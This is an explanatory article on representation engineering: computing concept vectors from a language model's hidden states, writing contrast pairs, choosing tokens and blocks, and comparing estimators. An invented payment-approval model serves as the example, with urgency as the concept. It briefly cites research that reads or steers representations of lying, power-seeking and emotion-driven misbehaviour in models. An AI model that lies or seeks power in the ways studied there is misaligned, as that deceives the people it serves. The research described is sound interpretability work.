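# Representation engineering: measuring and subtracting a learned attribute in a language model's hidden states

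## What a concept vector is and where the idea came from

Representation engineering is a set of techniques for measuring and changing what a language model represents internally as it processes text. The model turns each piece of its input into a long list of numbers, which it revises many times before producing an output. A concept vector is a direction in the space of these lists that a researcher computes to represent one attribute of the text, such as urgency, gender or optimism. Researchers can score how strongly the model represents that attribute in a new input by measuring how far the input's numbers lie along the direction. Subtracting the vector while the model runs is meant to weaken the attribute's effect on the output. The field is young. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025)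 reviews more than 130 papers, over 100 of them from the preceding year.

In an invented example, a company lets a language model approve or refuse payment requests that arrive by email. Two requests name the same supplier, sum and invoice, but one adds that the contract will be lost unless the money is sent within the hour. The company suspects that the extra sentence makes approval more likely, which anyone forging a request could exploit.

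How urgent the model takes a message to be (level) is different from how much urgency changes its decision (influence). Level can be measured from a single message, but measuring influence requires comparing what the model does with two messages that differ only in urgency. The model might register a deadline strongly and still approve the same requests it would have approved anyway, or register it faintly and change its decision on borderline cases. The average level doesn't measure influence either. In a week when every supplier is in a hurry, all the scores rise, but the gap in approvals between hurried and calm versions of the same request may stay the same.

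### Hidden states and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Nearly all current models use a design called the transformer, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes step by step. The model first looks up each token's embedding, a fixed list of numbers. In GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model, the list has 1,600 entries.

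The lists then pass through a stack of transformer blocks, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part collects information from earlier tokens, so that the numbers for "transfer" can come to reflect a "today" that stood three words before it. The feed-forward part works on each token's list separately. Neither part replaces the list it receives. Each adds its result:

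new list = old list + attention output + feed-forward output

The attention part updates the sum before the feed-forward part uses it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and its value for one token after a given block is a hidden state. A model with 40 blocks that processes a 100-token email produces 4,000 hidden states, so researchers have to choose which ones to examine. After the last block, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws the next token from those probabilities. In the payment case, that token might be "Approve" or "Refuse".

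Attention carries information forward, so the hidden state of the last token can hold information about the whole message. Each block adds its output to the residual stream, and an engineer can add a vector in the same way. Every later block then works on the result. Modern models rescale the stream before each part of a block uses it, so the size of the added vector matters relative to what is already in the stream.

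### The dot product and the projection

The rest requires very little mathematics. A vector is a list of numbers, which you can picture as an arrow from the origin to a point. The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The length of a vector is the square root of its dot product with itself.

As another invented example, suppose hidden states had only two entries and the concept vector for urgency was v = (0.6, 0.8). Its length is 1, since 0.6² + 0.8² = 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The calm payment request has the hidden state (2, 1) and the urgent one has (5, 5). The projection score is the dot product of a hidden state with a unit-length concept vector. The calm request scores 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, and the urgent one scores 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7.

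Multiplying v by the score gives the projection, the part of the hidden state that lies along v. The rest of the hidden state is perpendicular to v, so its dot product with v is zero.

| Invented request | Hidden state | Projection score | Part along v | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | (2, 1) | 2 | (1.2, 1.6) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Urgent | (5, 5) | 7 | (4.2, 5.6) | (0.8, −0.6) |

The remainders agree because these numbers make the two requests differ in urgency and nothing else. Real hidden states are never so obliging.

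### The assumption underneath

The linear representation hypothesis is the usual explanation for why a direction might be related to urgency. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) popularised the hypothesis in the form that features of the input correspond to directions in the space of a network's internal values. Chris Olah of Anthropic later found that wording confusing. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal research notes, Olah separated the claim that features are one-dimensional from the claim that they behave linearly, and judged linear behaviour to be more fundamental.

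- Composition as addition: when several concepts are present at once, their vectors add up. The hidden state for an urgent request from a known supplier is roughly the urgency vector plus a vector for the known supplier, plus whatever else the message contains.
- Intensity as scaling: more of a concept means a longer vector in the same direction. In the invented numbers the urgent request is the calm one plus 5 times v, and a mildly urgent request might be the calm one plus 2 times v, which comes to (3.2, 2.6) and scores 4.

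Together these explain why something as crude as a dot product could read off an intensity. Write a hidden state as h = r + s·v + t·w, where s is the amount of urgency, w is the unit vector of some other concept, t is the amount of that concept, and r is everything else. Then

h · v = r · v + s + t (w · v)

If w is nearly perpendicular to v, the last term almost vanishes, and the score rises by one for every unit of urgency. A space of thousands of dimensions has plenty of room for this, since even random directions in it are nearly perpendicular. If w is not perpendicular to v, the other concept also affects the urgency score. The term r · v is an offset, so a score of zero need not mean "no urgency", and the calm request above scores 2.

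All this is an assumption, and most people who use it don't test it. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, sorted the literature by how each paper uses the idea, and the longest list by far is of papers that take it as given to justify their linear tools. It does not hold for everything. Some models, for instance, lay out the days of the week in a circle. The payment company only needs the assumption to hold for urgency in one model, at the blocks where it intends to work, on the kind of email it receives. Lee and colleagues argue that any such claim is well defined only once someone has fixed the model, the location inside it, the definition of the feature and the data.

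### From word vectors to representation engineering

The idea predates the transformer. Around 2013, researchers noticed that in word embeddings, which assign one fixed vector to each word, the difference between "king" and "queen" roughly equals the difference between "man" and "woman". In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) used such differences to measure gender bias. They took an embedding built from Google News articles, with 300 numbers per word, and projected the vectors for occupations onto the direction from "he" to "she". "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were at the "she" end, and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" were at the "he" end.

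They then tried to remove the bias by editing only words that are gender-neutral by definition. A word such as "nurse" should end up equally far from "he" and "she", but "father" should keep its tie to "man", because gender is part of its meaning. This restriction is still worth copying. Urgency in a payment request can likewise be either a bias or part of the meaning, and a model that could no longer distinguish an invoice due today from one due next month would be worse at its job.

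A word embedding gives "nurse" the same vector in every sentence, whereas a hidden state depends on the context and the layer. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) worked with the hidden states of image classifiers. To get a vector for "striped", they collected pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, recorded the network's hidden states for both, and trained a linear classifier to tell them apart. (A linear classifier trained on a language model's hidden states is called a linear probe.) They called the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary a "concept activation vector". When they sorted photographs of stripes by similarity to a vector for "CEO", pinstripes ranked highest.

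Kim and colleagues also studied an early version of the influence question by measuring how sensitive the prediction "zebra" is to stripes. They moved the internal state a tiny step along the "striped" vector and measured how fast the network's score for "zebra" changed, which is the dot product of the vector with the gradient of that score. Their summary figure is the share of zebra pictures for which the score goes up. This is close to influence in the payment case but not the same, because it changes the network's internal state instead of comparing a real pair of pictures, with and without stripes. A set of randomly chosen pictures also yields a vector, and you can't tell from the vector alone that it is meaningless. So they repeated the training, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and kept only concepts whose results were consistent.

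The next step was to add such a vector to a language model's hidden states to change its output. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) did this in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, using only two prompts to make the vector. They ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", recorded the hidden states at one chosen depth, and subtracted the "Hate" states from the "Love" states. Two prompts that ideally differ only in the attribute are called a contrast pair. They multiplied the difference by a strength and added it to the residual stream while the model continued some other text. One model completed "I hate you because" with an insult, but when the vector was added, the continuation began "you are so beautiful". A vector for weddings, added to GPT-2-XL at the best depth, raised the share of outputs containing wedding words from about 2% to more than 90%. Editing hidden states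 during a run to change a model's behaviour is now generally called steering. Earlier researchers had also steered language models, but many of them had to search for each vector by numerical optimisation, whereas this method needed only a subtraction.

The name "representation engineering" comes from Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*. They proposed a top-down approach that starts with the pattern across a whole hidden state, in contrast to interpretability research that traces individual neurons and the connections between them. They divided the work into reading and control. Reading means finding a direction for a concept and scoring new inputs by the dot product of their hidden states with that direction. Control means changing the hidden states by adding the vector, subtracting it or removing their component along it. One vector can do both. In *Unsupervised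 Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans use a single gender vector to measure a model's representation of gender and to manipulate it.

The division between reading and control matches the one between level and influence fairly well. Zou and colleagues write that reading provides evidence only of a correlation between the internal state and the concept. A direction that measures a concept well may also fail to control anything. So a high urgency score on an email doesn't prove that urgency affected the decision.

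### Access, and the alternative of simply asking

Both the score and the subtraction require the model's hidden states, which a chat service or a programming interface that returns only text does not supply. The payment company would have to run a model whose weights are public, or get the developer to do the work. Developers do use their access this way. For example, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, located representations of emotion concepts inside Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to the summary in *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), steering these representations changed the model's preferences and how often it misbehaved. Measuring influence alone requires no special access, because anyone who can send the model two versions of a request can compare the decisions.

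Instead of subtracting a vector, the company could add a line to the prompt telling the model to disregard time pressure. This takes almost no effort and works with any model, so the company should probably try it first. Turner and colleagues turned to hidden states partly because they considered prompting unreliable. Wehner and colleagues add that an operator can switch steering on or off, or set its strength, for each request, with no retraining and hardly any extra computation. Subtraction also works as an experiment in a way that an instruction doesn't, because if the decision changes when the urgency vector is removed, that is some evidence that the model was using what the vector represents. Wehner and colleagues conclude from published comparisons that steering tends to control behaviour better than prompting does, though this general tendency is weak evidence about urgency in one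 payment model.

Instead of measuring urgency by projection, the company could ask its model to rate each email's urgency from 0 to 10. Zou and colleagues compared these two methods for truthfulness, using multiple-choice questions that invite common misconceptions. They had three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2-Chat rate the truthfulness of each answer in words, and they also scored the answers by projection on a truthfulness direction, which they computed from three different sets of examples. In the smallest model, the ratings identified the right answer 32% of the time and the projection scores 55 to 59%. In the middle model, the two methods were nearly equal, at 50% for the ratings and 50 to 54% for the projection scores. In the largest, the ratings were right 59% of the time and the projection scores 66 to 70%. The company would do well to compare the two methods on its own emails before relying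 on either.

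## Writing the contrasting prompts and recording the hidden states

A concept vector comes from differences between hidden states, so it represents whatever consistently separates the two sets of prompts, even if their author didn't intend it. Most of the payment company's work in measuring urgency is therefore writing the prompts carefully.

### Three designs

The most direct design is a set of texts that differ in the attribute, such as an urgent message and a calm one. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) compared the accuracy and length of six models' answers to 2,017 test questions, asked once normally and once with an added sentence such as "I'm in a big hurry right now. Please give me the answer quickly!!!" These prompts are flawed for computing a vector because the two versions always differ in length as well as urgency.

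Another design keeps the text the same and puts opposite instructions in front of it. A tutorial with code, vgel.me's *Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip*, starts from about 300 simple facts. Before each fact, it tells the model to pretend to be either an honest or an untruthful person. The code then cuts each fact off after one token, two tokens and so on, which turns one fact into many pairs. This takes little work, but it assumes that the model takes on the role. Wehner and colleagues point out that a model told to be dishonest might represent "the human wants me to be dishonest" instead of dishonesty itself.

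In the remaining design, the researcher asks the model about the attribute. Zou and colleagues use a concept template that begins "Consider the amount of [concept] in the following:", then gives the text, and ends "The amount of [concept] is". The model's next word would have to state the amount, so its hidden states at that point should contain an estimate. They found that vivid texts without such a question don't reliably produce a clear signal. With the question, even unlabelled texts paired at random often worked. The fixed words around the text are called a prompt wrapper. Their wording matters, and Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026) picked each of their wrappers from two to nine candidates in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*.

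The concept template is for properties that a model can recognise in a text, such as truthfulness or risk. Zou and colleagues use a function template for things a model does, such as lying or seeking power. It contains an ordinary instruction, a prompt that either calls for the behaviour or serves as a reference without it, and the model's answer. For power-seeking, they tell the model to play an ambitious, power-seeking person in one version and a docile, power-averse person in the other. They record the hidden state at every token of the answer because the model has to keep up the behaviour throughout.

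The payment company wants to measure how urgent the model takes a message to be, so the concept template is the right one. Telling the model to act as if it were in a hurry would probably give a vector for hurried answers, which may have little to do with whether a supplier is in a hurry. The company could reasonably start by putting urgent and calm messages into the template's question about urgency.

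### Four pairs for urgency, and a bad one

These four contrast pairs are invented.

| Urgent | Calm |
|---|---|
| Invoice 4417 for €3,200 is attached. We need the payment within the hour. | Invoice 4417 for €3,200 is attached. We need the payment within the quarter. |
| Could you settle the March cleaning bill of €640 immediately, please? | Could you settle the March cleaning bill of €640 eventually, please? |
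| The venue wants its €1,500 deposit by noon today, or our booking lapses. | The venue wants its €1,500 deposit by late autumn, or our booking lapses. |
| Hi Sam, the courier refund of €85 is still open. This one is really pressing. | Hi Sam, the courier refund of €85 is still open. This one is hardly pressing. |

The two prompts in each pair have the same sum, tone and number of words. Both mention timing, so the vector shouldn't simply represent whether a prompt mentions a deadline. Both prompts in the third pair threaten a loss, and both in the fourth use the word "pressing". Equal word counts don't guarantee equal token counts, so the company should check the token counts with the model's own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

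Now compare this pair, also invented:

- Urgent: "Pay Marlow the €48,000 now, you clowns."
- Calm: "Good morning Sam, could you please pay Marlow Print's invoice for €480 at some point this quarter? Many thanks."

The urgent message is also shorter, ruder and about a hundred times as much money. If concepts add up as the linear representation hypothesis holds, the difference between the two hidden states is roughly

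difference = urgency + rudeness + larger sum + shorter text

with some weight on each term. Averaging over 200 pairs with the same faults leaves all four terms in place. The resulting vector would give a high score to an insulting complaint about a large invoice with no deadline, and too low a score to a courteous forgery that asks for €480 within the hour. Subtracting it might also make the model less sensitive to the size of a payment, which it ought to notice.

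The repair is to keep one message and change only the timing:

- Urgent: "Good morning Sam, could you please pay Marlow Print's invoice for €480 before noon today? Many thanks."
- Calm: "Good morning Sam, could you please pay Marlow Print's invoice for €480 before next summer? Many thanks."

Prompt length can carry a lot of information. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) found that the number of tokens in a programming task alone predicted, better than chance, whether a model's first attempt would be right. It corrected for this by estimating how each of the 2,560 entries of the hidden state varied with prompt length and subtracting that part. Matching the lengths of the contrasting prompts in advance is simpler.

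Published pairs also sometimes differ in more than the intended attribute. To get a vector for formality, *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts "Draft a professional email summarizing quarterly performance" with "Text a friend about how the quarter went", which also changes the medium and the recipient. To avoid a similar problem, the vgel.me tutorial contrasts "high on psychedelic drugs" with the odd phrase "sober from psychedelic drugs", because "sober" alone would also suggest alcohol.

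A language model can write the pairs of prompts. The generation prompt in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) requires both prompts in a pair to have the same sentence structure, length and context. It also specifies an opposite for each concept, such as insecurity for pride and rigid compliance for creativity. The choice of opposite partly determines the vector. For example, subtracting the hidden states of leisurely messages from those of urgent ones may not give the same direction as subtracting those of messages that never mention time. Wehner and colleagues warn that generated text can contain the generating model's biases and errors, so someone should still read the pairs.

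### How many pairs, and how to vary them

Zou and colleagues found that 5 to 128 pairs are typically enough. They computed one truthfulness direction from five examples and used another five to choose its sign and the best block. It did about as well as a direction made with fifty examples. Other researchers tend to use more. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) uses about 50 pairs per behaviour, and most papers that Wehner and colleagues surveyed use between 100 and 1,000 samples. In *VSPO* (2026), a vector for expertise improved quickly over the first 100 to 150 pairs and then levelled off. Nobody has a general rule, but short messages are easy to write, so 100 to 200 pairs seems a sensible start for the company.

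Adding pairs seems to help more than making them more extreme. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering improved as the number of examples grew, even though the average gap between positive and negative hidden states shrank. But Zou and colleagues report more consistent results when the attribute varies more within a pair. A clear difference in urgency between the two messages is therefore useful, but it doesn't have to be extreme.

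Two hundred rewordings of one message are little more useful than one pair. The set should vary the supplier, the kind of payment, the sender's tone and how the message expresses urgency, such as by a deadline, an adverb or a threatened loss. Subtraction largely cancels whatever the two texts in a pair share, and averaging tends to remove whatever varies at random from pair to pair. If the texts are not matched, only the averaging helps. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), the score of one simple averaging method fell by 46% when about 90% of the examples came from one group of topics.

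Features that are hard to hold fixed should be equally common on both sides. If some urgent messages are curt, the same number of calm ones should be curt. Vocabulary should be balanced too, because a keyword can appear without the concept. Hazenoot and colleagues note that a sentence with the word "green" could be about a traffic light and not the environment. The company could therefore include a bill from an urgent care clinic, with 90 days to pay, among its calm messages. In multiple-choice prompts, the answer that shows the attribute should have a randomly chosen letter, or the vector may partly represent the letter "A".

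The company also needs a held-out set of messages in another format, which it doesn't use to build the vector. If the pairs are emails, the held-out messages could be chat messages, voicemail transcripts and notes on invoice forms. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* holds out 50 prompts, some on a different topic and some in a different genre. The company needs another small set for choosing the token and the block, because tuning those choices on the held-out messages would make the result look better than it is. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) reserves 10% of its test sentences for selecting the block and the steering strength.

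### Which token to record

At each block, researchers usually keep the hidden state of one token or an average over several.

The last token is the usual choice, because only its hidden state can reflect the whole prompt. In the concept template, the last token is the word "is" just before the amount.

An alternative is the token that names the attribute, here "urgency", where the model's representation of the concept should be strong. This token has to come after the message, because the hidden state of an earlier word can't contain information about it. Zou and colleagues tested both positions with prompts that suggested a random answer. In the smallest LLaMA-2-Chat model, these suggestions lowered accuracy at judging how happy a scenario was from 79% to 68% with the last token, but only from 77% to 75% with the word "happiness". Using the attribute's name could therefore help when a sender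 writes "this is purely routine" above a one-hour deadline.

Averaging the hidden states over all tokens picks up urgency anywhere in the text, but one urgent sentence in a long email barely changes the average. Hazenoot and colleagues compared the last token, the average and the maximum, which keeps the largest value of each entry across all tokens. Their best linear probe for environmental content used the last token, while their best probes for social and governance content used the maximum.

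In a chat model "the last token" is ambiguous, because the software adds several formatting tokens after the user's message to open the model's turn. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, tried four of these tokens in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, on 512 concepts. The share of concepts they could steer ranged from 27% to 61%, depending only on the token recorded. The best token also varied with the kind of concept. One position worked for 75% of fears and 73% of moods, and another for 9% of fears and 99% of moods. When they chose a token separately for each block, using the one that had the highest attention to the instruction that evoked the concept, the overall share rose to 78%. These results are a good reason to write down the exact position and use it for every new message,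 although they measure steering rather than scoring.

### Which block to record

Which block to record depends on which token is used. In early blocks, information about a concept is mostly at the words that express it, because attention has not yet carried it to the end of the prompt. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) studies early layers, so it records hidden states at the concept's own words rather than at the last token. Zou and colleagues got high accuracy on happiness from the concept word in middle blocks, and from the last token in middle and later blocks. The very last blocks can be a poor choice because the model is by then computing its prediction of a particular next word. In a LLaMA model without chat training, truthfulness was often harder to read in those blocks.

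Middle blocks are a starting guess and no more. According to *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026), the useful blocks depend strongly on the concept, and a method can look unreliable merely because someone fixed one block for all concepts. The same work offers a check that requires no steering. For each block, take the difference between the two hidden states of every pair, scale it to length 1, and average the dot products between all these differences:

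agreement = average of dᵢ · dⱼ over all i ≠ j

An agreement near 1 means that all the pairs differ in the same direction, and an agreement near 0 means that their differences have little in common. Blocks with high agreement were more often good places to steer. However, high agreement could come from a flaw shared by the pairs rather than from urgency. For example, two hundred pairs might agree very closely if the urgent message is always ruder.

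Another shortcut, from *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), is to apply the model's final word-prediction step to the hidden states of every block and pick the block where the concept is most readable. In a small Gemma model, that block matched or nearly matched the best one for four of five concept families.

The company can record the hidden states from every block and choose a block later, using the small set reserved for that purpose. With 200 pairs, a 40-block model and one token per prompt, this produces 16,000 hidden states, which is very little data.

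### Why the pair can stop before the answer

All of these pairs end before the model answers, although the company cares most about the answer. Clark (2026), in *AntiPaSTO*, calls such prompts, which differ by a phrase, incomplete contrast pairs. In one example, both prompts ask "What is the capital of France?", but one first states that the model is honest and the other that it is dishonest. The two hidden states at the final token are about 95% the same. If the model continued, it might answer "Paris" to one prompt and "Berlin" to the other. Clark argues that the small difference between the hidden states must already contain some of the information that selects between these answers.

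Stopping at the end of the prompt also keeps the answer's words out of the recording. If the urgent prompts ended in "Approve" and the calm ones in "Refuse", the vector could represent those two words. Clark adds that hidden states recorded partway through an answer are specific to that answer, whereas every possible answer starts from the end of the prompt.

The argument has a gap, which Clark partly concedes. The final token need not hold everything that shapes the answer, because later tokens can still attend to the word "dishonest". The hidden state recorded at the final token may also be incomplete, because later blocks can add information from earlier in the message. The gap should matter less for a one-word decision than for a long reply, because fewer later tokens can attend to the earlier text.

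Clark trained a small add-on to the model's weights on 800 such pairs and tested it on 1,360 moral dilemmas. In a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model, the add-on scored 31.2 on Clark's measure of correct changes in the model's answers, compared with 4.5 for telling the model to be honest or dishonest, so the unfinished prompts did contain a usable signal. But the add-on also changed 47% of the answers to control questions that should have stayed the same. Adding a vector computed by plain arithmetic from the hidden states scored zero on the same measure.

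## Computing the vector from the recorded hidden states

Once the company has a hidden state for every prompt, it has to combine them into one direction. A rule for doing this is called an estimator, and different estimators can return different directions from the same hidden states. To see why, suppose hidden states have three entries and the company has recorded two contrast pairs.

| Invented pair | Urgent | Calm | Urgent minus calm |
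|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 5, 1) | (1, 1, 3) | (3, 4, −2) |
| B | (6, 5, 3) | (3, 1, 1) | (3, 4, 2) |
| Average | (5, 5, 2) | (2, 1, 2) | (3, 4, 0) |

In both pairs, urgency raises the first entry by 3 and the middle entry by 4. The last entry falls in one pair and rises in the other, so it presumably reflects something other than urgency, such as how formal the message is.

### The difference of means

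The simplest estimator subtracts the average calm hidden state from the average urgent one:

v = (5, 5, 2) − (2, 1, 2) = (3, 4, 0)

The length of v is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the unit vector is u = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The projection scores on u are 6.4 and 7.6 for the two urgent prompts and 1.4 and 2.6 for the two calm ones.

This method requires only labels marking each prompt as urgent or calm. It has no settings and no training step. The resulting vector equals the average of the pair differences, which is the vector with the smallest total squared distance to them. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025) describe this method in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes* as the most widely used way to compute a steering vector.

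The company should store v as well as u, because scaling v to length 1 discards its original length. That length, 5, is a natural unit for the strength of an edit, since adding v to the average calm hidden state gives exactly the average urgent one.

### Principal component analysis, and how it can delete the signal

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. It first subtracts the points' average from each of them, which is called centring. Then it looks for the unit vector w that maximises

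average of ((dᵢ − d̄) · w)²

where the dᵢ are the points and d̄ is their average. Zou and colleagues apply PCA to the differences between paired hidden states and use the direction it returns, the first principal component, as their concept vector.

Standard PCA software centres the data by default, which would remove the urgency signal here. The two differences in the table are (3, 4, −2) and (3, 4, 2), and their average, (3, 4, 0), is the urgency signal. Subtracting it leaves (0, 0, −2) and (0, 0, 2), so PCA returns (0, 0, 1), which is perpendicular to u and unrelated to urgency. With 200 real pairs, the software would also return a vector without warning.

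Flipping the sign of every second difference before running PCA fixes this. The points are then (3, 4, −2) and (−3, −4, −2), with an average of (0, 0, −2). Centring leaves (3, 4, 0) and (−3, −4, 0), and the direction of greatest variation is u again. Zou and colleagues flip signs this way for behaviours such as lying, where every difference runs from the reference prompt to the prompt that calls for the behaviour. They use plain differences for concepts. If unlabelled texts are paired at random, roughly half the differences that contain the concept already point each way, so centring does little harm. The problem is most likely to arise when the urgent message comes first in every pair. Skipping the centring also works in that case, because the average squared dot product is then 25 along u and only 4 along (0, 0, 1).

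PCA can return either u or −u, because squaring the scores removes their sign. The company has to score some labelled prompts and reverse the vector if the calm ones score higher. On −u, the average urgent prompt scores −7 and the average calm one −2, so the vector needs reversing. If the company used −u by mistake, it would increase urgency whenever it tried to subtract it.

PCA also picks the direction of largest variation, even if that isn't the direction of interest. If the last entries of the two differences had been −6 and 6, PCA without centring would have returned (0, 0, 1), because 36 is more than 25. The difference of means would still have been (3, 4, 0). PCA makes sense for unlabelled texts, but the company wrote its own pairs and knows which messages are urgent, so it has little reason to use PCA.

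### Linear probes

A linear probe learns a weight vector w and an offset b so that w · h + b is positive for urgent hidden states and negative for calm ones, and w is then used as the concept vector. One common version, logistic regression, chooses the weights that make the correct labels most probable. Another, the ridge classifier, uses least squares to predict +1 for urgent states and −1 for calm ones, with a penalty for large weights. Both methods need labeled hidden states, but the states do not have to come in pairs.

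A probe optimises the separation between the groups, which depends on how much the hidden states vary within each group as well as on how far apart the averages are. For two groups of equal size, the ridge classifier's weights point along

(S + λI)⁻¹ v

Here S is the covariance matrix within the groups, which records how much the entries vary and whether they vary together. I is the identity matrix, and λ is the ridge term, set by the strength of the penalty. In the invented numbers, the first and last entries have a within-group variance of 1 and the middle entry has none, since it is 5 in both urgent prompts and 1 in both calm ones. The covariances happen to cancel between the groups, so the formula just divides each entry of v by its variance plus the ridge term. With a ridge term of 1:

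(3/(1 + 1), 4/(0 + 1), 0/(1 + 1)) = (1.5, 4, 0)

This vector is about 16 degrees from u. With a ridge term of 0.1, it would be roughly (2.7, 40, 0), which points almost entirely along the second axis.

This is sensible for classification, because an entry that doesn't vary within a group is good evidence. But a cue can be consistent without being important. Suppose a fourth entry is 0.5 in both urgent prompts and 0 in both calm ones, because both urgent prompts happen to end in an exclamation mark. The difference of means would give it a weight of 0.5, compared with 3 and 4 for the entries that matter. A probe with a ridge term of 0.01 would give it 50, compared with about 3 for the first entry. That probe would do very well on new prompts if the urgent ones also ended in exclamation marks and the calm ones didn't. But subtracting its vector would remove far more of the exclamation mark,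 relative to the first entry, than subtracting the difference of means would.

A larger ridge penalty reduces this problem because the probe's direction approaches that of v as λ grows. The penalty matters more in real models than in this example. A few hundred hidden states with thousands of entries each can usually be separated perfectly along many directions, and only the penalty determines which one the probe finds. Hazenoot and colleagues use a strong penalty.

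### The Recursive Feature Machine

A linear probe assumes that one direction separates urgent from calm messages everywhere. The Recursive Feature Machine drops that assumption while it learns and returns to directions at the end. According to Hazenoot and colleagues, Radhakrishnan and colleagues introduced the algorithm in 2024, and Beaglehole and colleagues used its vectors in 2026 to steer and monitor models across hundreds of concepts. It works as follows:

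1. Train a non-linear predictor f of the label. The usual choice is a kernel machine, which predicts the label of a new hidden state from its similarity to the labelled ones.
2. At every training example, compute the gradient g of f, the direction in which a small step would raise the prediction fastest.
3. Multiply each gradient by itself to form a matrix, g gᵀ, and average these matrices. The result is the average gradient outer product, or AGOP.
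4. Use the AGOP to redefine similarity, so that differences along influential directions count for more, and repeat from the start.
5. Take the top eigenvectors of the final AGOP, which are the directions to which the predictor is most sensitive.

Suppose the gradient of f is (3, 4, 1) at two of the four hidden states from the invented prompts and (3, 4, −1) at the other two. The top eigenvector of the AGOP is then u, with an eigenvalue of 25, and the next is (0, 0, 1), with an eigenvalue of 1. If f were linear, its gradient would be the same everywhere and the method would return the probe's weights. The extra computation is therefore useful only if the label depends nonlinearly on the hidden state.

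The sign is arbitrary here too, because g and −g give the same matrix. Hazenoot and colleagues reverse any eigenvector whose scores correlate negatively with the labels. They trained on 1,000 labelled sentences and kept five eigenvectors per block rather than a single concept vector. The predictor is still fitted to the labels, so the exclamation mark could skew it, as it could a probe. On their own task of measuring concepts in text, the simpler linear probes were more accurate.

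### Weighting the prompts by the model's own answers

Cyberey and colleagues do without human labels by asking the model. Their prompts contain a sentence and tell the model to respond with the gender it indicates. They then compare the probabilities of the possible next words. For urgency, the corresponding score would be

s = P(words for urgent) − P(words for calm)

A prompt counts as urgent if s is above 0.05, calm if it is below −0.05 and neutral in between. Let n be the average hidden state of the neutral prompts. The urgent side of the vector is the weighted average

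Σ s (h − n) / Σ s

over the urgent prompts, and the calm side has the same formula over the calm prompts. Cyberey and colleagues scale both sides to length 1 and subtract one from the other. They sampled 800 prompts for each gender.

The weights give a prompt more influence when the model's confidence about it is higher. If the scores of the two invented urgent prompts were 0.2 and 0.6, their average would move from (5, 5, 2) to (5.5, 5, 2.5), closer to the second prompt. The neutral average affects the result only because the two sides are rescaled; otherwise it would cancel out in the final subtraction. The rescaling makes the urgent and calm sides contribute equally, even when one lies much further from neutral.

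Cyberey and colleagues also use the score s to choose the block. For each block, they find the prompts in a separate set that have a projection opposite in sign to s. They penalise each mismatch by the square of s, so an error on a clear case counts more than one on a borderline case. They pick the block with the smallest total error, excluding the 5% of blocks nearest the output.

The method requires a list of words for each side and a model that answers with those words. The researchers had to supply the beginning of the answer for some of the models they tested. The method suits the company's question fairly well, since the company wants to know how urgent *the model* rates a message. But if the model misclassifies an urgent care clinic's bill as an urgent request, the error becomes part of the vector, and only human labels would reveal it.

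### Filtering the hidden states with a sparse autoencoder

Averaging over a few hundred prompts does not remove all unrelated variation. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) try to remove more of it with a sparse autoencoder before computing the vector, in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each hidden state from a few features selected from a very large set. The one they used for Llama-3.1-8B has 131,072 features.

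One method filters the hidden states through an autoencoder before computing the vector. It keeps the 1,000 to 10,000 features whose average activity differs most between prompts that show the concept and prompts that don't, and sets the rest to zero. It then rebuilds the hidden states, adds back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reproduce, and computes a difference of means or a probe as usual.

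The filter is meant to remove the many features that differ slightly between the groups by chance. It doesn't correct for badly matched pairs. If the urgent messages are consistently ruder, a rudeness feature will have a large gap and the filter will keep it. Someone could then delete that feature by hand, which is an advantage over a plain average, where rudeness and urgency are already mixed. The method mainly requires a sparse autoencoder for the exact model and block. Many models have none, and training one takes much more work than writing 200 contrast pairs.

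### Training the vector by gradient descent

None of the estimators so far checks what happens to the model's output when someone adds the vector. Gradient descent starts from the output instead. The researcher collects prompts with the replies that the steered model should give, begins with an arbitrary vector, and adjusts it in small steps to reduce a loss such as

loss = −log P(desired reply, with the vector added) + β × KL

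The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the model's predictions with and without the vector, and β sets how strongly training penalizes unwanted changes. Hewitt (2026) trains vectors with this kind of objective in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. The method needs example replies and enough memory to compute gradients through the model, but the model's weights stay fixed.

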